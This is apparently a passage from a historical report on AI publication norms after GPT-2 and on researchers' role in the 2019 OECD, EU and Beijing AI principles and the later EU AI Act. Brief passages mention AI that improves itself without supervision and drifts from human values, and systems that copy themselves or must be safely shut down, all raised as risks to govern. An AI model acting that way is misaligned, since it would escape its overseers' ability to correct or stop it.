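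Afterward, 20 AI researchers answered a short survey. One group thought openness was still best in almost all cases, another favored review before publication, and a third preferred sharing within trusted circles. They agreed that any restrictions on publication should follow common rules rather than each organization's own, but their disagreement about openness suggested that such rules would be hard to write. The hosts acknowledged that 20 people at such events were not a representative sample.

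OpenAI and the Partnership on AI (PAI) began a joint research project on publication norms in June. PAI collected questions for researchers to ask about their own work and set out alternatives to full release. A team could publish on a fixed date, wait until another group was close to the same result, or give access only to people who asked. PAI also considered having researchers who delayed a paper publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that they could later prove they had it first.

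PAI also acknowledged that publication norms could go wrong. A company might cite responsibility as an excuse to protect its trade secrets, or a review process might suit large labs and burden small ones. The project ended with a white paper that made six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. PAI had no means of enforcing them.

### The comparison with software flaws

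Both sides of the argument over GPT-2 cited a practice from computer security. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they usually tell its maker first and publish after the maker has had time to fix it. OpenAI called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for this practice. Gokaslan cited the same practice in arguing against OpenAI, pointing out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

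In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that the comparison is misleading. In their account, whether publication helps attackers or defenders depends partly on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. The balance also depends on whether defenders have a fix available, how many people will work on it and how easily it can spread.

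Defenders do well in software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Misuse of AI more often exploits ordinary social habits, which can't be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone, exploiting the way people recognize one another by voice. PAI ran into the same problem when it asked who should get advance warning of a method for faking video, because such a method exploits human eyesight and no company is responsible for fixing that.

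Even with detection, the comparison is still imperfect. "Defending Against Neural Fake News," the paper that introduced Grover, reports that once the articles caught by its detector were filtered out, the rest were harder to detect. An attacker can do the same filtering before posting anything.

Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the common argument that a lab may as well publish because someone else soon will. If every lab reasons this way, the result gets published even if all of them would have preferred to wait. They wanted researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is sound ethical reasoning, but in the case of GPT-2, the argument they rejected was right that someone else would soon publish.

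They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of labs, so their conclusion alone does not show that a lab should withhold anything. They also did not measure actual misuse. Both had links to OpenAI through this work, as Dafoe had commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement, and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, a GovAI affiliate, commented on their paper.

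### What machine learning researchers thought

The most vocal critics of OpenAI may not have represented the views of the wider field. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The survey ran from September 16 to October 13, 2019. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least part of it.

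Of the respondents, 59% agreed that research institutions should review work before publication if it had some chance of doing harm, though only 20% agreed strongly. While 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most thought sharing the model should be encouraged rather than required, so by their standard OpenAI had departed from custom in February without breaching an obligation.

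The support for review is easier to overstate because the question described serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, which a researcher could favor while opposing any actual delay. Researchers who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to agree. The low response rate adds some doubt, although Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents and found no worrying bias.

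### What became of OpenAI's recommendations

In its final report on GPT-2, OpenAI recommended that AI developers build frameworks for weighing the tradeoffs of publication, infrastructure for many organizations to analyze risks together, and channels for labs to talk to one another.

The first made the most visible progress. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to submit a statement of their work's possible effects on society. It also rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advice from ethics reviewers. OpenAI deserves only part of the credit, since other computer scientists had separately called for authors to discuss the harms of their research.

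OpenAI's four university partnerships were a small working example of shared risk analysis, and governments have since set up bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, that test some advanced models. Communication between labs was the hardest to achieve. OpenAI noted in August 2019 that such talks required candor about proprietary systems, and that it was often unclear whom to approach at another organization. In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum partly to share safety information, but by then they were also competing for customers.

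Staged release as OpenAI practiced it in 2019, ending with the full weights public, did not become standard practice at the leading American labs. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and offered access through an online interface, an option PAI had also listed. This lets a developer limit each customer's use of a model and cut off anyone who abuses it, which is impossible once the weights are public. It also lets the developer charge for access. That makes PAI's worry about trade secrets difficult to resolve, because a lab with commercial reasons for secrecy now behaves the same way as a lab with safety reasons.

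GPT-2 soon stopped being worth protecting. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost of training a model of its class at around $20. Jack Clark, who had worked on the release at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, reflected that year that people can correctly predict a development and still be badly wrong about its timing.

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of new language models for the first time since GPT-2, though these were not its strongest models. As of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still keep the weights of their most capable models private and sell access to the models.

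## Researchers' part in the OECD, EU and Beijing AI principles

While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, three bodies published general, legally non-binding principles for AI within seven weeks. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published its principles on April 8, 2019. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, followed on May 22, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on May 25.

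Researchers took part in all three processes, but serving on a committee does not by itself show influence. Better evidence is a final text that contains something a researcher proposed and earlier drafts lacked.

| | OECD | EU | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body in charge | OECD, advised by its expert group, AIGO | AI HLEG, appointed by the European Commission | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
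| Researchers' main route | Invited experts and national delegates | Members of the group, and a public consultation | Lead drafter, and institutes that endorsed the text |
| Published in 2019 | May 22 | April 8 | May 25 |
| Content | 5 principles, 5 recommendations to governments | 4 principles, 7 requirements, a checklist | 15 principles |
| Legal status | Not binding, but adopted by governments | Voluntary | No legal force |

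### The OECD's expert group

The OECD set up the expert group AIGO in 2018 to work out the scope of principles that governments could adopt the following year, according to the World Government Summit's *AIGO expert group meeting in partnership with OECD*. The OECD's published membership list has 55 names. Governments and the European Commission supplied 33, and associations of businesses, trade unions, engineers and civil society groups supplied nine. The other 13 were invited experts.

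Most of the researchers were in this last group. They included two people each from MIT and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Nozha Boujemaa of the French computer science institute INRIA, and Nicolas Miailhe of the nonprofit AI Initiative. Jack Clark came from OpenAI and Verity Harding from DeepMind. A few academics, including professors from two Japanese universities, sat as national delegates. Nobody on the list came from GovAI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) or CSET, which opened after the group had finished its work.

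AIGO met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once at MIT and finally in Dubai. Its proposals then went to the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, where government officials negotiated the wording. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both bodies. Ministers adopted the result as an OECD Recommendation on May 22, and 42 countries signed up. A Recommendation isn't legally binding, but the OECD expects those countries to try to carry it out.

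The five principles ask that AI should:

- benefit people and the planet
- respect human rights, democratic values and fairness
- be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge its results
- be robust, secure and safe
- have someone accountable for it

The recommendations ask governments to invest in research, support the data and computing that AI needs, adapt their regulations, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally.

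The experts' clearest contribution was the definition of an AI system. One AIGO subgroup, led by the Slovenian AI researcher Marko Grobelnik and the Mexican regulator Javier Juárez Mojica, worked on defining AI. Another, led by Boujemaa and Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation, described the stages of an AI system's life. The Recommendation used AIGO's account of both. Clark and Harding are on the membership list, which establishes that they took part but not what they contributed.

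In June 2019 the G20's trade and digital ministers, meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. They supported the five principles but only "took note" of the recommendations to governments. The endorsement added China, which was neither an OECD member nor one of the 42 signatories. So many governments could agree easily partly because the principles contained few specific requests. The technology news site TechNode called them bland.

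### The EU's expert group and its draft

The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company employees among the 52 members, or 26 including industry lobbyists. Only four members were experts in ethics. At least one member, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER and the Future of Life Institute, was worried about extreme risks. Boujemaa and the Polish delegate Robert Kroplewski belonged to both the AI HLEG and AIGO.

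The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on December 18, 2018. The group took its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project led by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, and credited the project. Four came from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and be fair. AI4People had added the fifth, "explicability", which covers understanding how a system works and knowing who is responsible for it. Floridi and three of his AI4People co-authors, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and IBM's Francesca Rossi, also sat on the expert group.

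AI4People is the best-documented academic influence on the EU text. Through it, earlier principles could also influence the text indirectly, because AI4People had compared six existing sets, including the Asilomar principles and those of the Partnership on AI.

The public could comment on the draft until February 1, 2019, and submitted more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page (2018). The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the draft was too negative about AI. Nine specialists in ethics, law and society prepared the response from CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers.

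The final guidelines dropped "do good" as a separate principle and cut the draft's ten requirements to seven:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Most of the reduction came from merging pairs, such as robustness with safety. Societal and environmental well-being was a new requirement. The group also revised a checklist that developers could use on their own systems, and companies and other organizations tested it until December 2019. The final version followed in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*.

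### Metzinger and the red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the AI HLEG, became the guidelines' best-known critic. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had been assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, they proposed red lines against research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

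Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members had pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organization BEUC, another member, gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, as the main advocate of the change. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Metzinger had already complained in public before the guidelines came out, describing them as "strongly industry-dominated" in his slides for an event at the European Parliament on March 19, *AI at the service of society* (Metzinger, 2019).

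The public consultation can't have caused the softening, which had already begun. The December draft already discussed the four uses as "critical concerns", and the group admitted there that its members could not agree on how serious these concerns were.

Metzinger was right that the group had removed its list of forbidden uses, but he went too far in telling Klöver and Fanta that the final text contained no non-negotiable principles. The guidelines call some rights, such as human dignity, absolute, and advise developers not to proceed with a system in its existing form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. Unlike a ban on scoring citizens, this general warning leaves the developer to decide when it applies.

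He also made the broader charge that companies engage in "ethics washing", promoting ethical debate to put off binding law. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reports his call for universities to take the debate out of industry's hands. There was some evidence of delay inside the AI HLEG itself, which had suspended discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late.

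Metzinger still considered the guidelines the best text on the subject in the world, though he called them a compromise of which he was "not proud" in an op-ed reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Other members were more content. Floridi's *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* praised the guidelines as a clear benchmark for judging whether people develop AI responsibly, but he was not a neutral judge, since they were based on his own project's framework.

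The same expert group soon reversed the defeat over red lines. Its second report, in June 2019, recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals with AI.

### The dispute over long-term risks

For researchers who studied extreme risks, the most important deletion was the December draft's section on longer-term concerns, including conscious machines and AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. Industry pressure does not explain this deletion. A footnote warned that self-improving AI might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully. The draft called these scenarios speculative and perhaps very unlikely, but argued that the possible harm justified some research.

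Klöver and Fanta reported that the academics Dignum and Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. The final guidelines have only a short paragraph recommending regular reviews of long-term concerns. The examples are in a footnote, along with a note that many members found them unrealistic.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who studies AI risk, helped Metzinger draft text for the guidelines late in the process. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, wrote that none of it was in the final version. His account is useful because government advisers seldom publicize their failures.

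### What Cambridge can claim

CSER had more success with practical suggestions. Avin and Belfield, in *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, drew most of their 15 proposals from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that they had written with Dafoe, Toner, Clark, Brundage and others. Their main suggestions were:

- "red teams" of experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses
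- protection for whistleblowers
- assessment of risks before publication, as the Partnership on AI later considered
- monitoring of the hardware and data that go into AI

In a report to its management board, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said that this submission "helped influence" the guidelines, "affecting behaviour across Europe". The first part of the claim is plausible. The draft had suggested adversarial tests and "bounty hunting" but did not mention red teams, and Avin and Belfield listed whistleblowing among the methods it had missed. The final text recommends red teams and calls for protecting whistleblowers. It also tells developers to consider malicious use, citing the same passage of the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI that Avin and Belfield had quoted.

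The group could also have taken these ideas from another source. Red teaming was standard in computer security, hundreds of other people had commented, and Tallinn could have raised the same ideas inside the group. Nor did the group follow the submission on every point. It merged robustness and safety, which Avin and Belfield wanted to keep as separate requirements, and it did not take up the monitoring of hardware. CSER claimed an effect on behavior across Europe only months after the voluntary guidelines were published, too early for anyone to have measured it.

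CSER and researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute advised a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, which picked their submission as one of five to highlight from more than 150. This suggests that the panel read the advice with interest, but not that the advice changed its recommendations. CSER also sent advice to the US government on export controls and advised Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

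### The Beijing principles

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was the lead drafter of the 15 Beijing principles, according to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Peking University, Tsinghua University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the principles, as did an industry alliance whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

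The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) on May 25, according to the Academy's own date. Some sources, including a reprint in a German journal, date the release to May 28, but Xinhua, the state news agency, had already reported it by May 26 in *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

Seven of the Beijing principles concern research and development, three concern use, and five concern governance. Much of the content resembles the Western texts, including calls for privacy, fairness, transparency and control of risks. Two clauses stand out, one calling for cooperation across countries and disciplines to avoid a "malicious AI race" and the other encouraging continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and "Superintelligence". The EU group had confined these subjects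 to a footnote the month before, and the OECD principles do not mention them.

Brian Tse, the GovAI policy affiliate, had access to the Academy as an adviser, but nothing published connects him with particular wording. In its account of the release, the Academy names no drafter except Zeng, and the clauses could have come from other sources. Zeng ran a project that collected AI principles from around the world. The Asilomar principles of 2017 had already dealt with races and superintelligence, and OpenAI had published its charter, which warns of a competitive race to AGI, in Chinese as well as English.

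The Academy had backing from China's Ministry of Science and Technology. TechNode thought the ministry had very likely approved the text, but the State Council, China's cabinet, neither wrote nor endorsed it. TechNode also found it hard to take the principles seriously while the Chinese government was using facial recognition to watch ethnic minorities and companies that had endorsed them were building city surveillance systems. Chris Byrd, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, told the site that the world had enough AI principles and needed details.

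China's national government published a separate set of eight principles on June 17, 2019, including fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and "agile governance". They came from an expert committee set up by the science ministry and chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Zeng was also a member. The last principle calls for continued research on the risks of more advanced future AI, which is close to the Academy's clause but does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Zeng probably influenced the national text, since the two documents share an author and similar wording and appeared three weeks apart, though the committee could have reached the idea independently.

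### What the principles led to

The OECD set up permanent groups to build on its principles. According to its *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), it formed a larger network of experts, which first met in early 2020, and two years later created an official working party on AI governance. The working party shares the abbreviation AIGO with the original expert group. CSET, which had no part in the 2019 work, was now involved through Dewey Murdick, who led the network's work on classifying AI systems together with Clark and Grobelnik. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024, adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in harmful ways.

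The OECD's definition of an AI system had the most direct legal effect. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, uses nearly the same words as the OECD's updated definition. The AIGO subgroup's work in 2018 and 2019 can therefore be traced to a binding law, although officials and other experts had rewritten the subgroup's definition by then.

The EU guidelines also fed into the AI Act. When the European Commission published a white paper on AI regulation in February 2020, two ethicists from the AI HLEG complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that it had not listened to its own experts. Cambridge researchers Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) supported the Commission's aim of ensuring that AI was trustworthy and safe in *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*. In its 2021 proposal for the Act,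 the Commission stated that it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from the AI HLEG's guidelines. The Act's preamble lists all seven of the group's requirements.

The Act also restored much of what Metzinger had lost. It bans social scoring, restricts the police's use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Its preamble lists problems of controlling advanced models among the risks to watch. The law doesn't cover military systems, so it doesn't restrict autonomous weapons. The Act counts against the view that the ethics debate was merely a way to prevent regulation, though the law might have come sooner without that debate.

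China's expert committee followed its principles with a longer code of ethics in 2021. The country's binding AI rules came mainly from its internet regulator. They cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and have no clear link to the Academy's text. The Academy kept working on extreme risks, and in March 2024 it co-hosted a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists called for red lines, including a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval.
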